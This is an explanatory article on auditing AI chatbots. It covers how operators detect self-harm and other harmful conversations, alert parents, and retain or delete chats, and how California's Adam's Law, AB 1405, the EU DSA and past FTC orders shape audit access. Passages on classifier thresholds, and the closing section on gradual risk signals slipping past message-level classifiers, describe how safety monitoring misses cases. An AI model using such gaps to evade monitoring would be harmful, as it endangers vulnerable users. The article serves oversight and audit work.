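# Auditing AI Chatbots for Harmful Outputs and User Data Privacy

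## What a chatbot audit examines

In a chatbot audit, someone outside the company that runs an AI chatbot examines the service and judges the company's practices against a stated criterion. The criterion may be a law, a technical standard or a promise the company has made to its users. The company under review, called the operator, is the one that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company built the underlying language model.

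Operators promise to notice when a conversation turns dangerous and to act. They also make promises about the record of each conversation, including how long they keep it, who may read it and whether they train new models on it. Users can confirm very little of this because they see the chatbot's replies and almost nothing of how the operator handles the conversation.

### One conversation, from prompt to deletion

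Suppose a 16-year-old whose ChatGPT account is linked to a parent's account types that she wants to hurt herself. Her message goes through about seven stages, and an auditor can check a claim at each one.

The model receives more than the user's message. The operator's software adds hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, and may add details from earlier chats. It also treats the account as a teenager's or an adult's. OpenAI tells parents in its help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* that linking a teen's account adds safeguards against graphic content and romantic roleplay, among other things. To establish what the model received and how the software treated the account, an auditor would need the complete request and the account's settings at that minute, which only the operator has.

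Automated checks then look for danger. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists tools including blocklists, hash-matching (which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material) and classifiers. A classifier scores how likely a message or conversation is to belong to a category of harm, and the service flags it if the score is above a set threshold. To find out whether these checks ran on the girl's message, an auditor needs its log entry, showing which classifier ran, the score, the threshold in force that night and what the software did next.

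The reply is the only stage the user sees. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, distinguish two ways of moderating it. Developers can train the model to be cautious, or they can add a separate layer that blocks the model's answer and shows a stock refusal instead. Microsoft apparently added such a layer to its Copilot chatbot for election questions in May 2024. A tester outside the company can't always tell which mechanism produced a refusal. Claims about the reply itself are easier to check. If the operator promises that the chatbot will point the user to a crisis line, a tester can check saved transcripts from a test account to see whether it does. The tester needs to repeat the prompt, because the same words can produce different answers.

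By this point the service has stored the conversation and often related data. Anthropic, which operates the chatbot Claude, keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven, so one chat can leave several records kept for different lengths of time. To check a claim about storage, an auditor needs the records, their deletion dates, and a log of every person and program that opened them.

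Whether a person reads any of this usually depends on the flag. OpenAI writes that its team "may review flagged content", which is too vague for anyone to show that the company has broken its promise. It makes a firmer commitment to parents that specially trained reviewers will evaluate a serious self-harm concern before a notification goes out. An auditor can check this against the case file, which should show when the case entered the queue, who opened it and what they decided. The auditor would also ask for that reviewer's training record.

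Operators may also use conversations to train later models. For a teen whose account is linked to a parent's, the ChatGPT setting that permits this is on by default, and the parent can turn it off. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, allows the company to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even if the user has opted out. An opt-out may therefore fail to cover the conversations a user would most want it to cover. The decisive evidence is the operator's record of which conversations went into which training set, compared with the history of the user's setting.

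Finally she deletes the chat, and it disappears from her screen at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the chat from her account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. One such reason is a legal hold, a duty to keep records for a court case or investigation. OpenAI has had to explain to its users how a court order in its dispute with The New York Times affected their data. After 30 days, an auditor would search for the conversation's identifier in the live database, the backups and the safety archive, and ask for the list of holds that might justify keeping it.

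Financial auditors have long used a technique called a walkthrough, in which they follow a single item through every stage of a process. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, describes it in its standard *AS 2201*. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin until it appears in the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the staff and questioning them along the way. The board also ranks four ways of testing a control, from the weakest evidence to the strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again oneself. Asking is never sufficient evidence by itself. By that standard, much of what chatbot operators publish about their own safeguards is not sufficient either, since a help page is in effect a written answer to a question.

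### Audits, evaluations and investigations

AI researchers use the word "audit" loosely. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports audits of nine chatbots, in which simulated users with different mental-health vulnerabilities held 810 conversations. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The results are evidence of how those models answer people in distress, but not of whether anyone at the operator would have noticed the conversation or what happened to the record. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research on AI audits, identifies a similar slip in a medical study that claims to audit melanoma classification systems but measures only the model's performance.

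*Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" to mean a test that someone runs on a model during an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or characterizes an AI system or the organization behind it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets the relevant standards. In practice, an audit differs from an evaluation because it needs a criterion. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule, produces a score, but that score becomes an audit finding only once someone has decided which promise it tests and what score would be good enough to meet it.

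Scores also transfer imperfectly from the model to the product. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API, which programmers use, and through the ordinary chat website (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). Across nine benchmarks, the API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between two successive model versions, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Imitating the website's hidden instructions and settings did not reliably close the gap. The comparison is limited because companies do not generally reveal which exact version of a model answers on the website, and because most of the benchmarks tested general ability, with little on safety. The average gap is also fairly modest, but it varied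 with the system and the benchmark, so auditors cannot simply subtract it from a published score.

A regulator's investigation differs from an audit in its powers and outcome. Investigators usually start from a suspected breach, can demand records by law, and may end with a fine or a lawsuit, while an auditor ends with an opinion. The European Commission, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, treats audits as one of several sources regulators can use. It asks auditors for "reasonable" assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence, so a clean audit opinion does not rule out a breach. ChatGPT came under these rules in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

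### Who does the reviewing

An auditor hired by the operator can see the most, since the contract can give them access to records, systems and staff. The problem is that the company being audited pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues add that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods between industry jobs and audit jobs. A regulator doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill in this way.

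Watchdog groups and academics mostly work with what any user can see. Stanusch and colleagues, building on methods from the watchdog group AI Forensics, put election questions to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages and found large inconsistencies in moderation between languages. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus by sending it prompts. They found that it gave worse answers to prompts in minoritized English dialects, and that typos widened the gap. The great strength of such audits is that they need nobody's permission, but they can examine only the chatbot's replies. Stanusch and colleagues complain that they cannot see the companies' moderation decisions.

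Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe an operator's internal audit team as a management function that reports directly to the board. Such a team is not an external reviewer, however good its access. They also separate audits of the model from audits of the systems around it, such as logging, monitoring and incident response, and they judge that ordinary IT and security auditing skills carry over well to those systems. Much of a chatbot audit consists of examining these surrounding systems.

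### Three questions about an alert to a parent

In auditing, a control is a measure a company uses to make sure it keeps a rule or a promise. An auditor can check whether a control exists on paper, whether it operates, and whether it achieves its purpose. A control can pass one of these checks and still fail the next, as the alert to the girl's parent shows.

Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported that, at launch, a message suggesting a serious safety risk went to a human reviewer, and if the reviewer found it dangerous, OpenAI alerted the parent by email, text message and push notification. By October 2026, OpenAI's help page listed two more triggers, signs of disordered eating and the deactivation of a teen's account over conversations about violence. According to the page, notifications contain no transcript, may not arrive in the first few hours after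 the accounts are linked, and stop if the parent or the teen unlinks the accounts. An auditor would compare these descriptions with the manual the reviewers use.

Auditors test a control's operation by examining individual cases. With inside access, the auditor samples flagged conversations from linked teen accounts and checks whether a reviewer decided each one, whether an alert followed when the reviewer found serious danger, and how long this took. Without access, the auditor can run a seeded test by linking two test accounts, waiting out the first hours, writing a worrying message as the teen, and checking the parent's phone for an alert. Outsiders have done this with ChatGPT. If no alert arrives, the tester can't tell whether the classifier missed the message, the reviewer thought it not serious enough, or the text message to the parent wasn't delivered. The PCAOB allows that a control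 can be effective despite an occasional deviation, and notes that it generally takes less evidence to show that a control is failing than to show that it works.

The alert is meant to tell an adult about the danger in time to help. Even if it operates flawlessly, it can fail to do this, because the parent may not read the message until the next morning, or the girl may have unlinked the accounts the week before (the parent is notified of the unlinking but receives no more safety alerts). OpenAI warns that the notifications are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern. The verdict also depends on the criterion used. An alert that arrives after nine hours is consistent with OpenAI's warning, but it might fall short of California's new child-safety law for companion chatbots, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Under that law, an operator that chooses to notify a linked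 parent of an imminent threat must do so "as soon as practicable".

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. The PCAOB separates design effectiveness (whether a control would work if competent people ran it as prescribed) from operating effectiveness (whether they run it that way). Those two questions are nearly enough to assess a rule that two managers must sign every large cheque. For an alert that depends on a classifier's guess, someone also has to count the misses, because the software can run exactly as its designers intended and still miss half the children it is meant to detect.

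### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hypothetical service has 100,000 conversations in a week, and 100 of them meet the audit's definition of a serious risk of self-harm. The classifier flags 1,000 conversations.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of truly harmful conversations that the service flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful, here 80 of 1,000, or 8%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the service wrongly flags, here 920 of 99,900, or about 0.9%. Precision and the false-positive rate both reflect the same 920 mistakes, but precision is low because harmful conversations are rare. Their prevalence, or share of all conversations, is only 0.1%,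 so even a small error rate among harmless conversations produces far more false flags than true ones. This is also why a human reviewer checks flags before parents are alerted. Without that review, the service would send 920 false alerts.

Overall accuracy is close to useless here because a program that never flagged a conversation would score 99.9%, higher than the classifier's 99.06%.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. If the operator raises it, the classifier might flag only 200 conversations, 60 of them harmful. Precision rises from 8% to 30% and the reviewers' workload drops by four fifths, but the service misses 40 people instead of 20. An operator that advertises its precision should also report its recall, because recall matters most to the people the service misses.

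The operator may not know how many cases its software missed. Reviewers read the flagged conversations, so the operator's files can show how many of the 1,000 flags were correct. The 20 missed cases are among the 99,000 conversations that nobody has reviewed, and to find them someone would have to read private conversations that the software did not flag.

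## Who audits, under what rules, and with what access

Outside auditors can search unflagged conversations for missed cases only if a law or contract gives them access to the operator's records. Few laws provide this access, and the most detailed one for chatbots is California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It requires independent audits of some operators.

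### The audit under Adam's Law

Adam's Law applies to companion chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that a chatbot counts as one if it gives human-like answers, can keep up a relationship over several conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, they expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Customer-service bots, certain video-game bots and stand-alone voice assistants are not covered. An operator that identifies minors and keeps them out is exempt from most of the law, including the audit.

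An operator that admits children must have its chatbot audited by January 1, 2029, or before release if the chatbot launches after that date, and every two years after the first audit. It also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. This requirement depends on the operator's candor, since an operator that rates its new model as no riskier than the old one needs no extra audit. Until 2032, operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt from the audits, which probably excludes most specialized companion apps.

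The audit covers both harmful conversations and children's data, and the auditor describes the operator's controls for meeting the requirements in each area. For safety, the operator must have a crisis protocol, default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, and reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, such as encouraging self-harm or simulating romantic interest in the child. For privacy, the operator may not sell children's personal information, use or share it beyond what is necessary to provide the product, protect users or comply with the law, or target advertisements with what a child has said in a chat. The audit also covers a separate duty to preserve some records of self-harm conversations.

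Both parts leave gaps for the auditor. The operator must notify a linked parent, or connect the child to a crisis line, once it "determines there is a credible and imminent threat". The law sets no minimum for how many such threats the operator must detect, so one with a poor classifier will identify few threats but can respond correctly to each one it identifies. The law also never mentions model training, so someone has to decide whether training next year's model on a child's chats is "necessary" to maintain the product the child asked for. The auditor may well be the first to face that question.

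Enforcement also differs between the main safeguards and the data rules. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of the law and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over the main safeguards but not over the data rules, so if the auditor misses a violation of the data rules, families cannot bring it to light by suing over it under this law.

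### Two versions of one section

The audit rules are in section 21814, and GovBuddy's copy of the enacted text contains two versions of it. The shorter version applies if AB 1405, a companion bill on auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. Otherwise, the longer version applies. The governor also signed AB 1405, and California statutes ordinarily take effect on the following January 1, so the shorter version should apply.

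This matters because only the longer version contains the strictest provisions. It requires the lead auditor to sign the results under penalty of perjury, and the report to list the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest and their methods. Neither the auditor nor the operator may have a financial interest in the other, and the operator may pay for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the results. The official digest at the top of the law still describes the perjury signature, so anyone who reads only the digest will misunderstand what an auditor risks.

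Both versions give the auditor access to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the task, but let the operator restrict how the auditor uses it. To protect trade secrets, security, privacy or public safety, the operator may make the auditor read the material on the operator's premises, limit note-taking and copying, and forbid the auditor to keep anything. The operator must keep the documentation for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years after that.

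The auditor sends the operator a full report on the operator's policies, its measures against harm and the tests of those measures, its internal controls, and any material deviation from the law. Within 30 business days, the operator sends the state Attorney General a summary, which an officer of the operator attests is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator posts a high-level summary on its website. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and individual privacy, and must keep it confidential. Parents will therefore read the operator's account of the auditor's findings. The operator takes a legal risk if it misstates those findings, but an accurate summary can still reveal very little.

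### Who counts as an independent auditor

California's AB 1405, as enacted, creates a public register of AI auditors, which the state's Government Operations Agency must open by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, including the child safety audit. It doesn't include an audit of a promise that an operator has made only in its privacy policy, unless state law makes the promise binding.

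Registered auditors may not accept an audit if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not evaluate their own work, so a consulting firm may not build an operator's monitoring system one year and certify it the next. An auditing firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the operator on the matter under audit.

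The restriction on moving from auditor to operator is weaker. An auditor may not look for or accept a job with the operator during the audit, but may start one the week after it ends. Earlier drafts would have barred such jobs for 12 months. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods between audit jobs and industry jobs, but the rules require one only for people moving from industry to auditing.

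The two laws also seem to leave a gap in the first round of audits. Every chatbot already on the market needs its first audit by January 1, 2029, the same day that registration becomes compulsory for auditors and the agency must begin issuing registration numbers. Most of these audits will therefore happen in 2028, and AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered auditors. On a plain reading, Adam's Law requires someone who finishes an audit in November 2028 to be an "independent third-party auditor", but no detailed rule explains what that means. Licensed accountants would still have to follow their profession's own code. The legislature could still close the gap in the next two years.

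Registration proves little about an auditor's competence, because there is no exam. An auditor submits contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that names the standards it applies. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The register's main value is that it helps hold auditors accountable for misconduct. Anyone can report misconduct, auditing firms may not retaliate against employees who do so, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to respond.

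### Verification that nobody has to buy

A third California law, SB 813, covers auditors designated as independent verification organizations. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must decide by January 1, 2028, how auditors can earn that designation. To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measurements used in the assessment. It may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result, and it must report every year on its methods and any relevant change in its funding.

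The law expressly imposes no duty on developers or operators to hire a designated organization, and it doesn't mention users' conversations or their privacy. Such an organization could examine a chatbot's monitoring if an operator invited it to. Operators may have a reason to do so, because an audit done to a standard recognized under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. An operator that expects parents to sue over a child's death might pay a lot for that evidence.

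The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees all of it. The risks covered include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The article does not mention how companies should detect users in distress or handle their chats. An auditor hired under the accord could therefore give OpenAI or Google a clean report without examining any records of self-harm alerts.

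The companies agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is reasonable, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors.

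### Europe, Britain and other audit rules

The European Union goes further for the largest services, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to pay for a yearly audit. Auditors have stronger rights than in California, because the company must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their spoken or written questions. An auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, accept a fee that depends on the result, or have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months. The company must publish the audit report, although it can remove confidential passages.

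ChatGPT is so far the only chatbot subject to the audit rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA gives newly designated services four months to prepare, so the first audit report on ChatGPT is unlikely before 2027. The auditors will examine how OpenAI assesses and reduces certain risks, including those to minors, users' mental well-being and fundamental rights such as data protection. The audit will therefore cover both monitoring and privacy, but mostly through OpenAI's own risk assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, is more relevant to whether a deleted chat is really gone after 30 days. It lets regulators audit a company but doesn't require routine outside audits. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because its rules for ordinary chatbots mainly concern telling users that they are talking to a machine.

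In Britain, regulators decide whether to audit a service. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, inspect any service the act covers or make it pay for a report by a "skilled person". The Information Commissioner can order a compulsory audit of how an organization handles personal data. These powers can give regulators deeper access than a routine audit would, but they may never audit an operator that attracts no suspicion.

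California's privacy agency separately requires yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant security risk. The first reports from the largest businesses are due in April 2028. These audits can cover how a company retains and disposes of data, including a chatbot's stored conversations. They can include conversations with adults, to whom Adam's Law mostly does not apply. The auditor may be a company employee but may not rely primarily on management's assertions.

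### How Facebook passed its privacy assessments

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The order required Facebook to have an independent professional assess its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company, and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

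The assessments were attestations, in which Facebook's management described its privacy program and asserted that its controls were effective, and PwC gave an opinion on that assertion. PwC's opinion for the two years to February 2017 was favorable, even though *The Guardian* had reported in December 2015 that an app developer had obtained Facebook users' data and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The affair became a scandal in March 2018, and Facebook later estimated that it affected up to 87 million people.

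PwC asked questions, inspected documents and tested whether controls operated, but it worked from a list of controls that Facebook's management had drawn up. An assessor can confirm that every control on such a list operates and still miss a route by which data leaves the company, if that route has no control. The arrangement gave nobody a strong reason to look for such routes, because Facebook chose and paid the assessor and the public saw only redacted reports.

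The FTC changed the arrangement in 2019, when it imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order on Facebook (now Meta). Assessors must now base their findings on their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC approves the assessor and can remove it, and the order forbids the company from misleading the assessor. In May 2023, the agency announced that the assessor under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy program. Meta contested the agency's wider case. This history is consistent with the idea that assessors find more when they must gather their own evidence, though it covers only one company and two assessors, and the program may have changed between assessments.

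Neither Adam's Law nor AB 1405 contains the FTC's rule against relying on management. AB 1405 comes closest by requiring a registered auditor to include the documentation needed to show the basis of the results. An auditor could meet this requirement with signed statements from the operator's managers, unless its professional standards demand more. Accountants' standards do demand more, and under a related PCAOB rule, asking alone is never sufficient evidence. Auditors from other backgrounds may have no equivalent rule.

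### What each kind of access can prove

An auditor's access determines how far they can verify such assertions. OpenAI's promises to have a person review a case before it alerts a parent, and to delete chats within 30 days, are useful test cases.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | How the chatbot answered the tester's prompts, and whether an alert arrived | Whether a person reviewed the case, and what remains on the servers after deletion |
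| Documents | What reviewers are supposed to do, who is responsible, and when deletion should happen | Whether anyone follows the manual, and what it omits |
| Staff interviews | How reviewers understand the rules, and which shortcuts they take | Whether one person's account is true or typical |
| System access | The threshold now in force, how the classifier scores the auditor's own messages, and whether a deleted test chat still exists | Earlier settings without a change history, and databases nobody has disclosed |
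| Conversation logs | What happened in real cases, and how long each step took | Events the software never recorded, and records already deleted |

No row is enough by itself, and the most useful findings tend to come from comparing two. For example, the manual might give reviewers one hour to decide an urgent case, but a reviewer mentions in an interview that only two people work the night shift. The auditor then sorts the case log by hour and finds that decisions after midnight take four hours on average. The manual alone would have suggested a sound process, and the interview alone would have been one person's complaint. Without the interview, the auditor might have calculated only a daily average from the log, which would have hidden the problem.

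Outside testing is the only method where the operator doesn't choose what the tester sees, which is an advantage even though the method looks weak in the table. If a test account never receives a promised alert, that is evidence of a failure regardless of what is in the operator's manual.

Conversation logs come closest to showing what users experienced. They are also the most sensitive evidence, because an auditor who reads them may expose the users the audit is meant to protect. A log can show when a reviewer closed a case, but not whether the reviewer read the conversation carefully.

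### Are documents enough?

Adam's Law gives the auditor access to documents. These are mostly adequate for judging how an operator has designed a safeguard, but whether they are adequate for judging how the safeguard operates depends on what "documentation" includes. An auditor could argue that it covers case files, log exports and samples of flagged conversations, because nobody can report whether an operator "adhered to" its policies without seeing such records. That seems the better reading, since the law requires that report. But an operator might offer manuals, training records and meeting minutes, and insist that the auditor reasonably needs nothing more. The law gives no express right to interview staff, run tests or query a database, so the auditor would have to negotiate for each.

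Auditors need more than documents to assess effectiveness. Suppose a test report shows that the classifier caught 460 of 500 test messages about self-harm, a recall of 92%. The auditor can use the report to check the arithmetic and confirm that the test took place before release. But the report doesn't show whether employees wrote the messages in plain adult English, when real teenagers hint and joke, or whether engineers had already tuned the classifier on the same 500 messages. To find out, the auditor needs the messages themselves and a chance to run new ones through the classifier. The law requires the audit report to document "the testing that was performed" but doesn't specify who must perform it. An auditor can therefore comply by repeating the operator's 92% figure.

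AB 1405 offers a partial remedy by requiring registered auditors to describe any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available to them. An auditor who never got to run the classifier should therefore disclose that. Licensed accountants may instead follow their profession's reporting standards, which also address limits on scope. The disclosure of gaps could be the most informative page of the report, but the operator may be the only one who sees it. The summary for the Attorney General has to cover the findings listed in Adam's Law, which don't include gaps in access, and the website summary only has to describe the results.

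AB 1405 also conflicts in practice with Adam's Law. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, but Adam's Law lets operators forbid them to copy or keep material. An auditor who reads 200 case files on a locked screen and leaves without notes will struggle to defend the conclusions in 2035. A sensible contract would let the operator store a sealed copy of the evidence and would give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each file to show whether it has been changed since. The law allows such a contract but doesn't require it.

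Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would show readers how much confidence an audit deserves, given its access and depth. A level 1 audit covers a particular system over a limited time, with limited access to non-public information and considerable trust in what the company provides. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the organization as well as its systems. Levels 3 and 4 are for audits that have to withstand deception by the company itself. Level 4, the strictest, involves continuous verification that might satisfy governments relying on a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies among them.

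The scale is mainly about how much a finding depends on trusting the company, which matters just as much for alerts to parents, though the scale wasn't designed for them. An audit based only on documents the operator hands over would probably be level 1. It would move toward level 2 if the auditor could also draw its own sample from the logs, interview reviewers privately and test the classifier with its own messages. Levels 3 and 4 seem excessive for most chatbots. An operator could defeat a level 2 audit by hiding an entire archive of conversations, but so far the more common concern is that operators don't know how well their own systems work.

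Even a short public summary could include a label of this kind. The statement "The auditor found no material deviations" means more after three months of reviewing logs than after three days of reviewing policies, but California's rules do not currently require the operator to tell the public which kind of review took place.

### Cost, standards and trade secrets

The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed AB 1405 in a letter to the chair of the state Senate's appropriations committee while lawmakers were still drafting the bill. It had earlier warned that audits are costly and that the audit industry was still developing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025).

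The complaint about cost has less force against the final version of Adam's Law. Companies below $500 million in revenue are exempt for the first years, one audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and audits are normally two years apart. For a company above that threshold, the price of an audit is unlikely to decide whether a product survives. Cost is a more serious concern for the auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cited an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the auditor scheme. Under the enacted law, the agency may set registration fees high enough to recover its reasonable costs. If the old estimate held and 20 auditors registered, each would have to pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year for the agency to recover its costs in full. Large accounting firms could pay that, but a university group or a children's charity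 probably couldn't. The scheme has changed since the estimate, so the actual costs may be much lower.

The objection about immature standards is harder to answer. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", wording that allows for the possibility that none are. No accepted standard specifies what share of self-harm conversations a chatbot should detect or how quickly a reviewer should act, so two competent auditors could examine the same chatbot and reach opposite verdicts. Defenders of the laws can reply that standards tend to develop once people have to use them, and that SB 813 directs the state to convene working groups and align its criteria with existing standards. This is plausible, but the first child safety audits will come too soon to benefit much. Until standards mature, an audit report should include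 the measured results along with the verdict, so that readers with a stricter standard can reach their own.

Companies that operate in several jurisdictions also worry about paying for the same audit work repeatedly. Adam's Law lets an operator reuse an audit done under another law if the scope is substantially similar. A DSA audit of ChatGPT might qualify in part, although it wouldn't check whether California's one-hour session limit works. Reusing audits saves money, but it also gives operators an incentive to interpret "similar" too broadly.

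Lawmakers accommodated the objection about trade secrets more fully than any other. They limited copying, allowed redactions and made reports to the Attorney General confidential. In the law's findings, they gave the protection of companies' proprietary information as the reason. Safety also justifies some secrecy, because publishing a classifier's threshold or the phrases it looks for would help people evade it. That is a good reason to leave such details out of the public summary, but a poor reason to withhold them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. It also doesn't justify withholding results, because an operator can publish its classifier's recall, the number of cases the auditor examined and the median time to an alert without revealing how the classifier works.

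## How harmful conversations are detected and acted on

An operator handles harmful conversations through a monitoring pipeline of automated checks, human review and action. A dangerous conversation has to get through every stage before anyone helps. Suppose the software flags 80 out of 100 such conversations, and reviewers reach 90% of the flagged ones in time and correctly judge 90% of those they reach. Only about 65 of the 100 lead to the right action, although no single stage looks especially bad. An auditor therefore checks each stage separately, using a different record for each.

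| Stage | Input | Output | Typical failure | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm definitions | Laws, company policy, expert advice | Written categories with examples | A category leaves out a real danger | Every version of the policy, with dates |
| Input and output classifiers | One user message or one chatbot reply | A score for each category | Slang, jokes or a fictional framing lower the score | Classifier versions, test results and scores |
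| Conversation scoring | A whole chat, or several chats from one account | A score for the pattern | The software reads too little of the history | How much history it reads and how it combines scores |
| Threshold | A score | A flag or no flag | Someone raises it to reduce the workload | Date, reason and approver for each change |
| Queue | Flagged conversations | Cases in order of urgency | An urgent case waits behind trivial ones | Times of entry and opening, and the backlog |
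| Human review | The case file | A decision to dismiss, act or escalate | The reviewer sees too little context | Decisions, reasons and overrides |
| Action | The decision | A warning, ban, alert or police referral | The action comes too late or leaves the danger in place | Time and delivery of each action |
| Appeal | A user's complaint | A confirmed or reversed decision | A banned user gets no real second look, or a dangerous one gets back in | Reversals, reasons and who decided |

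### Definitions, scores and thresholds

OpenAI's moderation page, last updated in May 2026, describes several of these stages in a sentence or two each. The company uses classifiers and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), and it acts on user reports. It can warn users, stop them from sharing content, or restrict or close their accounts. The choice depends partly on how severe the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. The page gives no error rates, thresholds or review times.

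OpenAI applies two standards to violence. Its usage policies forbid threats, harassment and weapons development, among other things, and users who break them can lose their accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets a stricter test for calling the police, requiring "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A conversation can easily violate the usage policies without meeting this test. OpenAI has loosened the test since mid-2025, so an auditor needs the dated text of each version and should judge a decision by the version in force when the reviewer made it.

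Auditors also need a dated log of thresholds, which is of little use unless it records the classifier version as well. A score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, because retraining a classifier changes how its scores are distributed. If the threshold stays at 0.8, the new version might flag twice as many conversations as the old one, or half as many. Staffing figures help too. If the threshold goes up in the same week as the backlog, the operator may have chosen it to suit the number of reviewers it had. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised periodic assessments of the thresholds for violent activity, but didn't say how often they would happen or whether anyone outside the company would see the results.

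The auditor should also ask whether a score applies to the user's message or the chatbot's reply. An operator that checks only messages will miss dangerous answers to harmless-looking questions, while one that checks only replies will miss threats that the chatbot answers politely.

### How gradual harm escapes

A message-level classifier scores each message without considering earlier ones. In the hypothetical service described earlier, 1 conversation in 1,000 involved a serious risk of self-harm. Suppose a user mentions giving away some belongings, and suppose such remarks are twice as common in dangerous conversations as in harmless ones. The remark raises the odds of danger from 1:999 to 2:999, a probability of about 0.2%, which is far too low to flag.

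If the user makes ten remarks of that strength over a few weeks, and each is independent evidence, the odds double ten times and reach 1,024 to 999, so danger is slightly more likely than not. A classifier that scores the remarks separately gives each a probability of about 0.2% and flags none.

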